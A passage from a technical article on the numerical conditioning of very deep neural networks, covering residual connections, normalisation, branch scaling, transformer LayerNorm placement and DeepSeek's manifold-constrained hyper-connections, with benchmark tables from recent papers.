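Huang and colleagues proved that nonlinear networks with Gaussian and orthogonal weights train identically in the limit of infinite width, at fixed depth and with a small learning rate. This does not contradict the earlier results, because in that limit the depth-to-width ratio is zero and training depends on the initial weights only through averages that are the same for both initialisations. Their experiments confirmed the theorem, but used networks of only 5 and 9 layers, where a large difference would have been surprising anyway.

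Outside that limit, however, nearly linear tanh networks of 50 to 200 layers trained faster on CIFAR-10 with orthogonal weights than with Gaussian ones, and the gap widened with depth and with the learning rate. In a 100-layer example, the orthogonal network also finished with higher test accuracy.

That is an advantage over an equally deep plain network, which is a weak baseline. Depth itself brought little benefit. The 10,000-layer network reached 82% on CIFAR-10, no better than the best result Xiao and colleagues obtained at other depths with the same design, which shrinks the images early to save computation. A 50-layer network without that shrinking reached 89.9%, about equal to the best tanh result they found in the literature. They concluded that the accuracy of plain convolutional networks stops improving after tens or hundreds of layers, and that residual connections and batch normalisation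 probably do more than make deep networks trainable.

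## Residual networks with a thousand layers

In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues reported that adding layers to a plain image network could make it perform worse even on its training images, which overfitting could not explain. A deeper network can match a shallower one if its extra layers pass their input through unchanged, but gradient descent was not finding such solutions. The researchers therefore built networks from blocks that output x + f(x), the input plus a correction, so that a block passes its input through whenever f(x) is zero. In 2016 they trained a network of this kind with 1,001 layers.

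The skip connection carries the unchanged copy of x, and the residual branch is the function f that computes the correction. Earlier networks had used more general shortcuts between layers. According to Benning, Nourdin and Peccati (2026), in *Correlated initialization of deep residual networks*, He and colleagues compared several kinds of shortcut and got the best results when the shortcut left x unchanged.

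### The Jacobian of a residual block

A residual block computes x + f(x), so its Jacobian is I + J_f, where J_f is the Jacobian of the branch f. The identity matrix I is perfectly conditioned, and the branch only perturbs it. A plain layer has no identity term, so its Jacobian at initialization is a random matrix.

Let ρ be the largest singular value of J_f. For an input change v of length 1, J_f v has length at most ρ, so (I + J_f)v has a length between 1 − ρ and 1 + ρ. If ρ is below 1, the block cannot map any direction to zero, and

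κ(I + J_f) ≤ (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)

Baek (2026), in *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, proves this bound and multiplies it over all the blocks to get one for the whole network. For 1,000 blocks with the same ρ, the result depends enormously on ρ:

- ρ = 0.001 gives a κ of at most 7.4
- ρ = 0.01 gives at most 4.9 × 10⁸
- ρ = 0.1 gives at most 1.4 × 10⁸⁷

In the first case, float32 arithmetic has digits to spare. In the last, the bound guarantees nothing in any standard format.

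The bound stays finite at any depth if the residual branches shrink in inverse proportion to the depth. Peyré (2026), in *Training (very) deep ResNets*, sets ρ = K/L for a network of L blocks and shows that σmax is at most e^K, while σmin is at least (1 − K/L)^L, which approaches e^(−K). These bounds depend strongly on K. For example, ρ = 0.1 with 1,000 blocks gives K = 100, so the upper bound is e^100. The bounds cover only how signals and gradients propagate, and the loss can still have very flat regions that slow training.

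A network can reach the upper bound. The layer diag(1.1, 0.9) from the earlier hundred-layer example is a residual block whose branch has the Jacobian diag(0.1, −0.1). A thousand of these layers have κ = (1.1/0.9)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁸⁷, because every branch stretches the same direction.

Branches that stretch unrelated directions do far less damage. Suppose each layer keeps the singular values 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ, but its axes point at an independent random angle. A vector of length 1 at an angle θ to the stretched axis comes out with squared length

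1 + ρ² + 2ρ cos 2θ

For ρ below 1, the logarithm of this expression averages exactly zero over all angles, so a typical vector neither grows nor shrinks exponentially. Each layer also multiplies areas by (1 + ρ)(1 − ρ) = 1 − ρ². Since σmax does not shrink exponentially, σmin has to account for the whole loss of area, and

κ ≈ (1 − ρ²)^(−L)

For ρ = 0.1 and 1,000 layers, κ is about 23,000 when the branches are unrelated, compared with 10⁸⁷ when they are aligned. Individual networks vary around 23,000 by a factor of roughly 90 in either direction. When ρ is small, ln κ is about 2ρL for aligned branches and about ρ²L for unrelated ones. Keeping κ moderate as L grows therefore requires aligned branches to shrink in proportion to 1/L, but unrelated ones only in proportion to 1/√L.

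All of this assumes that ρ is below 1, which ordinary training does not enforce. If the branch is f(x) = −x, ρ is 1 and the block outputs zero for every input. If the branch is f(x) = 9x, ρ is 9, but the block only multiplies its input by 10, so κ is still 1. The guarantee therefore does not apply to a trained network with ρ above 1, though the network may still be well conditioned. For rounding errors, Baek uses only the upper limit 1 + ρ, which holds for any ρ. But if every block had a ρ of 1, this limit would allow an error to grow by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, about 10³⁰¹, over a thousand blocks.

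### Normalisation and skip connections together

The 1,001-layer network also contained normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a fixed size. Batch normalisation does this for each channel separately, using the channel's mean and standard deviation over a batch of inputs. In *Characterizing Well-Behaved vs. Pathological Deep Neural Networks*, Labatie (2019) analysed how batch normalisation interacts with skip connections in randomly initialised networks. The analysis adds a little noise to the input and tracks the ratio of noise to signal from layer to layer, where signal means the variation between inputs. The growth of this ratio resembles a relative condition number averaged over inputs and noise directions.

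In a plain ReLU network, batch normalisation makes this sensitivity grow exponentially with depth. It divides each channel by that channel's standard deviation, which amplifies channels with little signal, along with their noise. The ReLU activations add to the effect. Without normalisation, the sensitivity of Labatie's plain networks stopped growing, but nearly all the variation between inputs collapsed onto a single direction.

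Skip connections alone don't solve the problem either. If each branch preserves the squared length of its input on average, and its weights are independent of earlier weights, each block doubles the signal's mean squared length. Activations that start near 1 would overflow float16 after about 32 blocks and float32 after about 256.

The combination works because normalisation inside the branch holds the branch's output at a constant size, while the signal on the skip path keeps accumulating. After l blocks, the newest branch supplies only about 1/(l + 1) of the squared length of the total. Labatie shows that block l then multiplies the sensitivity by roughly

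√(1 + η/(l + 1))

where η is a constant that depends on the layers in the branch. The product of these factors grows like a power of the depth instead of exponentially.

For example, suppose each normalised layer on its own raises the sensitivity by 10%. A plain stack of 1,000 such layers multiplies it by 2.5 × 10⁴¹. If the same layers form 500 residual blocks of two layers each, η is 1.1⁴ − 1, or about 0.46, and the formula gives a total factor of about 4.

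Labatie measured both kinds of growth in networks with 512 channels, one with 200 plain layers and one with 500 two-layer residual blocks. The residual network changed about as much over its 500 blocks as the plain one did over its first 15 layers.

A simple count gives a similar number. If the newest branch supplies 1/(l + 1) of the signal after block l, a path traced from the output back to the input crosses an average of 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/501 ≈ 5.8 branches, or about 12 layers. These very deep networks are therefore well behaved at the start of training largely because most of their signal passes through only a few layers.

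### Scaling the branches

Multiplying each residual branch by a small constant λ, so that a block computes x + λf(x), also controls the size of the signal without normalisation. If the weights are independent and the branches preserve squared length, the mean squared length grows by a factor of (1 + λ²)^L over L blocks. For λ = 1 this factor is 2^L, which grows exponentially with depth. For λ = 1/√L it approaches e, about 2.7, as L increases, and for λ = 1/L it approaches 1.

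Benning and colleagues describe what happens as the depth L goes to infinity. They treat each block as a small step in time, so the activations trace a path from input to output. If the weights are independent from layer to layer, the steps partly cancel, as in a random walk. The right scaling factor λ is then 1/√L, and the path follows a stochastic differential equation. With a larger λ the signal explodes, and with a smaller one the network approaches the identity map.

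If the weights instead vary smoothly from one layer to the next, successive steps point in similar directions and add up. The right scaling is then 1/L, and the path follows an ordinary differential equation with no noise term. With 1/√L scaling, a thousand steps in the same direction would enlarge the signal by a factor of about 3 × 10¹³. The two scalings differ for the same reason that aligned and unrelated branches differ in the calculation of κ.

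The table combines these limits with the signal growth for 1,000 blocks and with accuracies from an experiment described below.

| Branch scaling λ | Growth of mean squared length, independent weights | Limit for independent weights | Limit for smoothly varying weights | CIFAR-10 accuracy without normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10³⁰¹ | explodes | explodes | did not train |
| 1/√L | 2.7 | stochastic differential equation | explodes | 86.8% |
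| 1/L | 1.001 | identity map | ordinary differential equation | 81.5% |

Benning and colleagues' new result covers the cases between independent and smooth weights. Suppose the correlation between weights k layers apart falls off like k^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. For Gaussian weights, they prove that the critical scaling λ is L^(−H) with H = 1 − α/2, up to slowly varying factors. For α = 0.5 and L = 1,000 layers, λ is about 0.0056, compared with 0.032 for independent weights and 0.001 for smooth ones. This confirms a conjecture that Marion and colleagues tested experimentally in 2025.

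With independent weights, the limit does not depend on the weights' distribution, provided they have mean zero and finite variance. With slowly fading correlations, the limit also depends on how the weights are generated. A nonzero mean forces the scaling back to 1/L, because its contribution adds up across layers. The theorem applies at initialisation and assumes a bounded activation such as tanh, which excludes ReLU.

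Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, derive the 1/L scaling in another way. Multiplying out a network's n blocks gives 2^n paths from input to output, each of which crosses some branches and skips the others. They argue that the signal explodes in unnormalised networks because the number of paths grows with depth. When each branch is scaled by λ = 1/n, the paths that cross k branches contribute about 1/k! in total, whatever the depth.

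They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with networks of 10, 100 and 1,000 blocks, each containing two convolutional layers. They tried ten learning rates for each setting and trained every network from five random starts. With λ = 1 and no normalisation, only the 10-block network trained. With λ = 1/n, all three depths trained, but the test accuracy was lower than with batch normalisation:

| Setting | 10 blocks | 100 blocks | 1,000 blocks |
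|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, batch normalisation | 90.0% | 89.0% | 88.3% |
| λ = 1/√n, no normalisation | 88.0% | 89.0% | 86.8% |
| λ = 1/n, no normalisation | 87.9% | 87.5% | 81.5% |

At 1,000 blocks, 1/n scaling performs almost 7 percentage points worse than batch normalisation, while 1/√n scaling performs only 1.5 points worse. Dherin and Munn suggest that 1/n suppresses the longer paths too strongly. This is consistent with the theory for independent weights, in which a deep network with 1/n scaling starts out close to the identity map.

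Counting paths also overstates how much the signal grows. At λ = 1/√n, the number of paths would allow the signal in a 1,000-block network to grow by the same factor of 3 × 10¹³ as before, yet this network trained well. Signals that take different paths through independent random weights mostly point in unrelated directions, so they do not add up. However, λ cannot be much larger than 1/√n. In a separate test with 16 blocks and a single learning rate, training failed for every larger λ that Dherin and Munn tried.

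### Where transformers put LayerNorm

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, alternate two kinds of residual branch. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network processes each token separately. Each branch with its skip connection is a sublayer, so a transformer layer has two.

Transformers usually normalise with LayerNorm or a close variant. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation s and multiplies by learned gains. With gains of 1, its Jacobian maps two directions to zero and multiplies all the others by 1/s. The two lost directions correspond to adding the same constant to every entry and to stretching the entries away from their mean. Strictly, κ is therefore infinite, but losing two directions out of a thousand or more is usually harmless, and the factor 1/s matters more. Trochelmann, Movahedi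 and colleagues (2026) prove in *KiteNorm* that, for any gains, σmax of this Jacobian is at most the largest gain divided by s.

The original transformer of 2017 used the Post-LN design, which applies LayerNorm after the addition and computes LN(x + f(x)). If x has a standard deviation of 1 and the branch adds an unrelated vector of the same size, the sum has a standard deviation of √2. LayerNorm then multiplies the signal on the skip path by 1/√2 in every sublayer. Over 1,024 sublayers, the combined factor is 2⁻⁵¹², or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵⁵. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, identify this repeated shrinking as the main reason why deep Post-LN networks fail.

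The calculation follows only the skip path. Gradients also travel through the branches, which can make up for the gradient lost along the skip path. But a network that relies on its branches to carry gradients behaves like a plain network and has the same conditioning problems.

Most current language models use Pre-LN, x + f(LN(x)), which does not normalize the skip path, so each sublayer's Jacobian is the identity plus a correction. The signal on the skip path accumulates, and each new branch becomes a smaller part of the total, as in Labatie's networks. If branches have constant size, the output of the thousandth is only about 3% as long as the signal it is added to. This dilution limits sensitivity to perturbations, but it also limits how much late layers can contribute.

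### Transformers with a thousand sublayers

In 2022, Hongyu Wang and colleagues scaled a Post-LN transformer, DeepNet, to 1,000 layers. They multiplied the skip path by a constant α greater than 1, which grew slowly with the network's depth, and shrank the initial weights of the branches. DeepNet worked well in encoder-decoder transformers, a type common in machine translation. Chen and Wei found it less stable in decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models, as did Trochelmann and colleagues.

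Chen and Wei's own design, KEEL, computes LN(αx + f(LN(x))) and sets α to the number of sublayers, L. Each sublayer then multiplies the skip path by L/√(L² + 1), and the product of these factors over 1,024 sublayers is 0.9995. KEEL is a normalised version of the 1/L scaling, because LayerNorm's output does not depend on the overall size of its input, so multiplying the skip path by L has the same effect as multiplying the branch by 1/L.

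Chen and Wei measured stability by steadily raising the learning rate until training broke down. With 512 sublayers, training failed above a learning rate of 0.00028 for ordinary Post-LN, 0.00035 for the DeepNet method, 0.0047 for Pre-LN and 0.0063 for KEEL.

They then trained Pre-LN and KEEL models on 250 billion tokens at four depths and averaged the scores on 14 tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and Chinese-language understanding.

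| Sublayers | Pre-LN average | KEEL average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 37.9 | 39.6 | 1.7 |
| 128 | 45.3 | 46.5 | 1.2 |
| 512 | 54.3 | 58.1 | 3.8 |
| 1,024 | 57.9 | 60.9 | 3.0 |

Chen and Wei call each sublayer a layer, so their 1,024-layer model has 512 layers by the usual count. Pre-LN also trained successfully at that depth, though it needed a lower learning rate than KEEL.

Trochelmann and colleagues could not reproduce KEEL's advantage. In their 48-layer models, which have 96 sublayers, KEEL reached a perplexity of 20.3 and Pre-LN 20.2. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Pre-LN also did better at 96 layers. Their Pre-LN baseline applies the same 1/√L scaling to the initial output weights of each branch, where L is the number of sublayers.

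The amount of training data may explain part of the disagreement. Chen and Wei advise against KEEL when data are scarce, and Trochelmann and colleagues trained on only 20 tokens per parameter. But KEEL beat Pre-LN in one of Chen and Wei's experiments with about 3 tokens per parameter, so differences between the baselines may matter more.

Trochelmann and colleagues' design, KiteNorm, reached a perplexity of 19.1 in the same 48-layer test. It scales the branches by one over the number of sublayers and keeps KEEL's second LayerNorm, but with a single learned gain instead of one per entry. It also adds a penalty to the loss whenever the variance entering the outer LayerNorm exceeds 1, because, according to their bound, a large variance makes the LayerNorm Jacobian shrink gradients. A 96-layer model with a high learning rate stayed stable with the penalty, but without it trained normally at first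 and later diverged. As with the orthogonal tanh networks, good behaviour at initialisation did not last through training by itself.

KiteNorm's advantage over Pre-LN held from 3 to 96 layers and in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Nobody has yet shown that it holds at a thousand layers.

### Whether the extra layers help

Like the 10,000-layer plain network, a residual network can train at great depth without benefiting from it. In Dherin and Munn's experiments with batch normalisation, accuracy fell slightly as the number of blocks rose from 10 to 1,000. Memory limits meant that the deepest networks had half as many channels, which may account for some of the later decline. The networks with 10 and 100 blocks had equal widths, so width does not explain the earlier decline.

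Making a network deeper at the same width also gives it more parameters, so the rising scores of Chen and Wei's language models do not show whether depth itself helped. They therefore compared models with 3 billion parameters each. A Pre-LN model with 512 narrow sublayers averaged 52.3, barely above the 52.2 of a model with 128 sublayers of twice the width, though the deeper model did better on some tests, including school mathematics problems (38.1 against 35.3). The 512-sublayer KEEL model averaged 55.5 and scored 43.8 on the mathematics problems. Chen and Wei did not report a wide KEEL model, so the comparison does not show how much of this gain came from depth.

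They also removed one layer at a time from trained models and measured how much the perplexity rose. Removing one of the first few layers ruined the model. Among the remaining layers, the damage increased with depth, both in their own models and in two open 80-layer models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B. Later layers should matter least according to the dilution argument. They may matter more because trained branches need not keep the constant size that the argument assumes, or because fewer layers follow them to compensate for a loss. Removing earlier layers did more damage in KEEL than in Pre-LN, which suggests that KEEL uses more of its depth.

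The largest gains from depth come in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Researchers in this field usually work with networks of 2 to 5 layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained networks of up to 1,024 layers to control simulated robots. The robots had to reach given positions or move objects to them, without demonstrations or hints about progress.

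The method, contrastive reinforcement learning, trains a critic and an actor together. The critic learns which actions lead towards a goal, and the actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. Both use residual blocks of four layers with LayerNorm, so a 1,024-layer network has 256 skip connections.

The score was the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spent near its goal. Going from 4 layers to as many as 64 multiplied the score by 2 to 5 on tasks with a robot arm, by more than 20 in long mazes with a four-legged robot, and by more than 50 on humanoid tasks. Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising smoothly. The humanoid threw itself towards the goal with 4 layers and walked there with 16. In a maze where a wall blocked the way, the robot fell over with a 64-layer network but learned to vault the wall with a 256-layer one.

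Wang and colleagues tested 1,024 layers only on the humanoid mazes, and performance kept improving in one of them. At that depth, the actor's loss exploded at the start of training despite skip connections and LayerNorm, so they kept the actor at 512 layers and made only the critic's networks deeper.

Depth was also a better use of parameters than width. In three environments, an 8-layer network with 256 units per layer outperformed 4-layer networks with up to 2,048 units. (The paper states that the number of parameters grows linearly with width and quadratically with depth. It is the other way round, which strengthens the case for depth.)

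A deeper network might do better only because it explores more and so collects better data. To test this, Wang and colleagues had one network collect all the data while a deep and a shallow network both learned from it. When the collector was deep, the deep learner clearly outperformed the shallow one, so the added layers helped with learning as well as exploration. When the collector was shallow, both learners did poorly.

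The gains depended heavily on the training method. With three standard methods based on temporal differences, which update each prediction using later predictions, performance did not improve beyond 4 layers and sometimes declined. Wang and colleagues also found little benefit from added depth when contrastive learning used a fixed set of recorded data instead of collecting its own. In that setting, the 4-layer networks often had the highest success rate.

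## A 27-billion-parameter model with several residual streams

In 2024, Defa Zhu and colleagues proposed hyper-connections, which carry several vectors, called streams, along a residual network's skip path instead of one. The network learns a matrix that combines the streams, and this matrix replaces the identity on the skip path. A signal that crosses many layers is then again multiplied by many matrices, whose product can be badly conditioned.

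In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek tested this design on a language model with 27 billion parameters. Training became unstable. They traced the problem to the matrix product and proposed a constraint to fix it.

### Mixing the streams

For each token, the network stores n streams of C numbers each, as the rows of a matrix X. Each sublayer F (attention or feed-forward) reads a weighted sum of the streams, computes its output and adds that output to every stream with a separate weight. The network also mixes the old streams with one another, using an n-by-n matrix H:

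X_{l+1} = H_l X_l + w_l F_l(r_l X_l)

The vector r_l holds the n read weights, and w_l holds the n write weights. The network calculates these weights and H_l for each token from the current streams and learned constants. With the usual n = 4, H_l has only 16 entries, and F still works on vectors of C numbers, so the model has a wider memory with little extra arithmetic.

The contents of the streams at sublayer l reach a later sublayer L multiplied by H_{L−1} · … · H_l. With a single stream and H = 1, this reduces to the ordinary skip path.

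In a preliminary test by Xie and colleagues, most of the benefit seemed to come from H. Learning the mixing alone lowered the loss by 0.022, and also learning the read and write weights lowered it by a further 0.005.

### A loss surge and a gain of 3,000

The 27-billion-parameter model had 30 transformer layers, or 60 sublayers, and four streams. Xie and colleagues trained it on 262 billion tokens in 50,000 steps. In the version with hyper-connections, the loss surged and the size of the gradients became erratic around step 12,000.

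They then measured the gain of the product of the mixing matrices. They define gain as the product's largest absolute row sum for the forward signal and its largest absolute column sum for the backward gradient. A row sum is the factor by which an output stream grows if all the input streams are equal, and a column sum is the corresponding factor for gradients. The gain peaked near 3,000 in this model, compared with 1 for an ordinary skip path.

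An increase of 14% per sublayer, compounded over 60 sublayers, is enough to produce such a number, even without a large increase at any single layer. With four streams, a row or column sum of 3,000 implies that σmax of the product is at least 1,500.

The surge and the large gain occurred in the same model, but that does not prove that one caused the other. The surge disappeared when the mixing matrices were constrained, which is better evidence. However, the constrained version also calculates its read and write weights differently, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the constraint.

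### Doubly stochastic matrices

Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) require every H to be doubly stochastic, meaning its entries are non-negative and each row and column sums to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones.

A doubly stochastic matrix cannot lengthen any vector. Garrett Birkhoff proved that every such matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices, which only reorder the streams. Reordering preserves length, and an average of vectors of equal length cannot be longer than they are. So σmax is at most 1, and it is exactly 1 because identical streams pass through unchanged.

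If A and B are doubly stochastic, so is their product AB. Both matrices leave the all-ones vector unchanged, so AB does too, and its rows sum to 1. The same argument applied to the transposes shows that its columns sum to 1, and its entries are non-negative because those of A and B are. The bound on σmax therefore holds at any depth.

To obtain a doubly stochastic matrix, the network exponentiates 16 unconstrained numbers, which makes them positive, and applies the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm. Each round divides every column by its sum and then every row by its sum. Dividing the rows shifts the column sums slightly away from 1, so the algorithm repeats. Starting from [[2, 1], [1, 1]], the column sums are 0.971 and 1.029 after one round, and 0.999 and 1.001 after two.

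Xie and colleagues stop after 20 rounds. Each round ends by normalizing the rows, so the row sums are exact, but the column sums have small errors that accumulate over the layers. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the backward gain of the product reached about 1.6, compared with nearly 3,000 before.

Li, Sha and Yang (2026), in *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, explain why 20 rounds can be too few. Close to the solution, each round multiplies the error by σ₂², where σ₂ is the second-largest singular value of the final matrix. In the two-by-two example, σ₂ is 0.17, so the error falls about 34-fold per round. If σ₂ is 0.99, 20 rounds remove only a third of the error. Liu, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, studied a model of 0.75 billion parameters and found larger errors than Xie and colleagues did. Column sums reached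 2.0 in single layers and 3.6 in the product over 28 layers. If a non-negative matrix has rows that sum to 1 and columns that sum to at most 3.6, its σmax is at most √3.6, or about 1.9.

Other designs avoid the error altogether. mHC-lite builds H as a weighted average of all the permutation matrices, of which there are 24 for four streams but 5,040 for seven. *TBP-mHC* (Lyubinin, 2026) instead fills in the matrix one entry at a time, keeping each within the range that the remaining row and column totals allow. This takes only (n − 1)² free numbers for n streams, or nine for four streams. In small language models, the validation loss averaged over five runs was 3.483 for mHC, 3.487 for mHC-lite and 3.486 for a variant of Lyubinin's method, so exact sums brought no visible benefit at that scale.

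### Benchmark results and DeepSeek-V4

Xie and colleagues compared three versions of the 27-billion-parameter model on eight tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

| Test | Single stream | Hyper-connections | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| HellaSwag | 73.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
| MATH | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
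| PIQA | 78.5 | 79.9 | 80.5 |
| TriviaQA | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |
| Average | 53.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 |

The unconstrained version beat the single-stream model on all eight tests, despite its loss surge and its gain of 3,000. Adding streams raised the average score by 3.6 points, and constraining them raised it by another 0.9. The large gain may have done limited damage because each sublayer normalises its input, which cancels any growth that all the streams share.

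With custom code, mHC added 6.7% to the training time. Most of the added time is spent moving four streams in and out of memory, and the overhead depends on the size of the model. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured an overhead of about 7% for layers 6,144 numbers wide, but 27% for layers 1,024 wide.

DeepSeek later used mHC in its V4 models. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the smaller model has 284 billion parameters and 43 layers, and the larger has 1.6 trillion parameters and 61 layers. Both have four streams and use 20 Sinkhorn-Knopp rounds, and DeepSeek trained each on more than 30 trillion tokens. If every sublayer has its own mixing matrix, as in the earlier experiment, a signal in the larger model passes through 122 of these matrices.

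The loss still spiked during training. DeepSeek's engineers linked the spikes to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks. They suppressed the spikes by using slightly older weights to choose the experts and by capping some activations at 10. Evidently, a bounded gain on the skip path does not prevent instability inside the branches. V4 outperforms its predecessor on most tests, but it also uses a new attention mechanism and was trained with a different optimiser, Muon, so the comparison does not isolate mHC's contribution.

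### Bounded gain and a growing condition number

Xie and colleagues describe signal propagation in mHC as well-conditioned. But a bounded gain is not enough for good conditioning, because the condition number κ also depends on the smallest singular value, σmin.

The mixing matrix [[0.9, 0.1], [0.1, 0.9]] changes two streams that hold 1 and 3 to 1.2 and 2.8. Their average stays at 2, while their difference is multiplied by 0.8. The singular values are therefore 1 and 0.8, as in the earlier diag(1, 0.8) example. After 60 layers, the product of the mixing matrices has a second singular value of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, so its κ is about 6.5 × 10⁵. DeepSeek's implementation stores the streams in bfloat16, where the true difference would fall below the rounding error after about 25 layers.

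Li and colleagues prove that any doubly stochastic mixing separates in this way. The average of the streams passes through with a gain of exactly 1, and each layer multiplies the size of the differences between streams by at most σ₂. This factor is no larger than 1 − n·min(H), where n is the number of streams and min(H) is the smallest entry of H. If the smallest entry is 0.02 and there are four streams, less than a tenth of any difference survives 30 layers. This fits the trained 27-billion-parameter model, where the entries of long products lay between about 0.17 and 0.35. Completely uniform mixing would make them all 0.25.

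The calculation so far leaves out the output that each sublayer adds to the streams. Sublayers add it with unequal weights, which creates new differences between the streams. In the two-stream example, if every layer adds a difference of size 1 in the same direction, the total difference settles at 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. If the directions are unrelated, its typical size is about 1.7. The streams therefore remain distinct, but their differences mostly reflect recent layers, because a difference added 20 layers earlier has shrunk to about 1% of its original size.

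In an mHC network, the average of the streams thus acts as an ordinary residual stream, and the extra streams add a short-term memory of recent layers. The network keeps everything a single stream would keep. The large κ means only that the extra streams cannot hold information across many layers.

These results describe the mixing matrices with their entries held fixed. The Jacobian of the whole network also includes contributions from the branches and from the way the entries of H change with the input, and doubly stochastic mixing bounds neither contribution.

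### Whether the streams need mixing

The identity matrix is also doubly stochastic, but it mixes nothing, and its κ is 1 at any depth. Liu and colleagues found that the trained matrices in their 0.75-billion-parameter mHC model stayed close to the identity, with the largest entry in each row typically between 0.90 and 1. Even this slight mixing accumulates over many layers. If each matrix keeps 95% of a stream and spreads the rest evenly over the other three, differences between streams shrink to 1.6% of their original size after 60 layers.

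Zhang and colleagues used models with 15 billion parameters to separate the effects of mixing from those of the read and write weights. Where the table lists weights as "fixed", each sublayer reads the plain average of the streams and writes its output equally to all of them.

| Read and write weights | Mixing | Loss | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single stream | none | 1.678 | 52.4 |
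| Fixed | doubly stochastic | 1.678 | 52.5 |
| Fixed | unconstrained | 1.660 | 56.0 |
| Learned | none | 1.660 | 55.4 |
| Learned | doubly stochastic (mHC) | 1.659 | 55.0 |
| Learned | unconstrained | 1.657 | 56.2 |

The network in the second row computes exactly what a single-stream network does. Its streams start as identical copies, every sublayer writes the same output to each, and a doubly stochastic matrix leaves identical streams unchanged. Since the first two rows describe equivalent networks, the differences between their scores, which reach 1.1 points on individual tests, give a rough idea of the noise.

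This equivalence does not apply to unconstrained mixing, because the rows of its mixing matrix need not sum to 1. It can therefore strengthen or weaken older outputs relative to newer ones, which explains how mixing alone could help so much in the preliminary test by Xie and colleagues. The same lack of constraint lets the gain grow to 3,000. Constraining the matrix prevents both the reweighting and the growth.

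Doubly stochastic mixing made no clear difference when the read and write weights were learned. In models with 30 billion parameters, mHC and unmixed streams both reached a loss of 1.561. On 14 tests, mHC averaged 62.9 and unmixed streams averaged 62.8, compared with 59.3 for a single stream.

Mixing may even make training less stable. Zhang and colleagues trained models with 230 billion parameters at ten times the normal learning rate. The gradient norm of the mHC model spiked to about 1.9 million, while that of the unmixed model stayed bounded. They recommend dropping the mixing. Their version, SimpleHC, does this and also calculates the read and write weights for four sublayers at once, which cuts the time overhead to 2.4% for the widest layers they tested. Tencent's Hy4 preview model also uses unmixed streams.

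### Other constraints on the mixing matrix

Several groups have instead tried to keep the mixing and improve its conditioning. The table compares their constraints for long products of exact matrices.

| Mixing matrix | Average of the streams | Differences between streams | κ of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | can grow or shrink | can grow or shrink | no limit |
| Doubly stochastic | unchanged | usually shrink | usually grows with depth |
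| Spectral sphere | unchanged | shrink only where the model learns to shrink them | 1 or more |
| Rotation | can turn into differences | can turn into an average | 1 |
| Identity | unchanged | unchanged | 1 |

The spectral-sphere design of Liu and colleagues keeps the row sums, column sums and σmax at 1 but allows negative entries, so a matrix can exchange information between streams without shrinking their differences. In the trained model, two of the three singular values that govern these differences stayed near 1, and the third fell as low as 0.77 in some layers.

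In three models with 0.75 to 1.5 billion parameters, this design beat mHC by about one point on average over eight tests, and unmixed streams by 0.5 to 1.1 points. These margins are small for such small models, which scored close to 25% on MMLU, the score expected from random guessing.

*oHC* (2026) restricts H to rotations of the four streams, and any product of rotations is perfectly conditioned. The only rotations that are also doubly stochastic are permutations, which just relabel the streams.

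However, Liu and colleagues tested their own orthogonal version, and its gradients stayed large and oscillated throughout training. It scored 0.3 to 1.5 points below the spectral-sphere design. They attribute this to the loss of the fixed average, because a rotation can move content from the average of the streams into the differences between them. If they are right, mixing with a κ of 1 is not enough for stable training. Li and colleagues describe a possible compromise that uses orthogonal matrices that leave identical streams unchanged. These matrices preserve both the average and the size of the differences.

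*cmHC* (2026) deliberately makes the conditioning slightly worse. Near-identity matrices pass little information between streams, so the method pulls each matrix partway towards uniform mixing. At the recommended strength, this multiplies every difference between streams by an extra factor of 0.96 per layer. Because the effect compounds, the method applies the pull only in the first few layers.

The experiments included small language models with 48 mixing layers, trained three times for each setting on a collection of web text:

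| Design | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Single stream | 3.244 |
| Four streams, unconstrained mixing | 3.236 |
| Four streams, strong pull in all layers | 3.217 |
| Four streams, mild pull in all layers | 3.203 |
| Four streams, mHC | 3.192 |
| Four streams, no mixing | 3.191 |
| Four streams, mild pull in the first two layers | 3.190 |

The last three results differ by no more than the variation between runs, so again mixing brought no clear benefit. The strong pull multiplies differences by at most 0.6 per layer, leaving only 1% of them after nine layers. This version still clearly beat a single stream, which suggests that even a very short memory of recent layers is useful.

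Unconstrained mixing did only slightly better than a single stream here, and it did worse on a second collection of web text (3.236 against 3.227). Its advantage in the 27-billion-parameter model therefore does not hold in every setting.

In larger models, the mild pull gave a lower training loss than mHC, by 0.002 at 6 billion parameters and by 0.016 at 300 billion, although the second figure comes from only 2,000 training steps. Neither comparison included unmixed streams, which had matched mHC in the smaller experiments.

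## The curvature of the training loss and the choice of optimiser

The speed of training depends on how the loss curves as the weights change. The conditioning of this curvature depends in large part on the conditioning of the layers, but also on the training data. An optimiser can compensate for poor conditioning without changing the network.

### A loss with two weights

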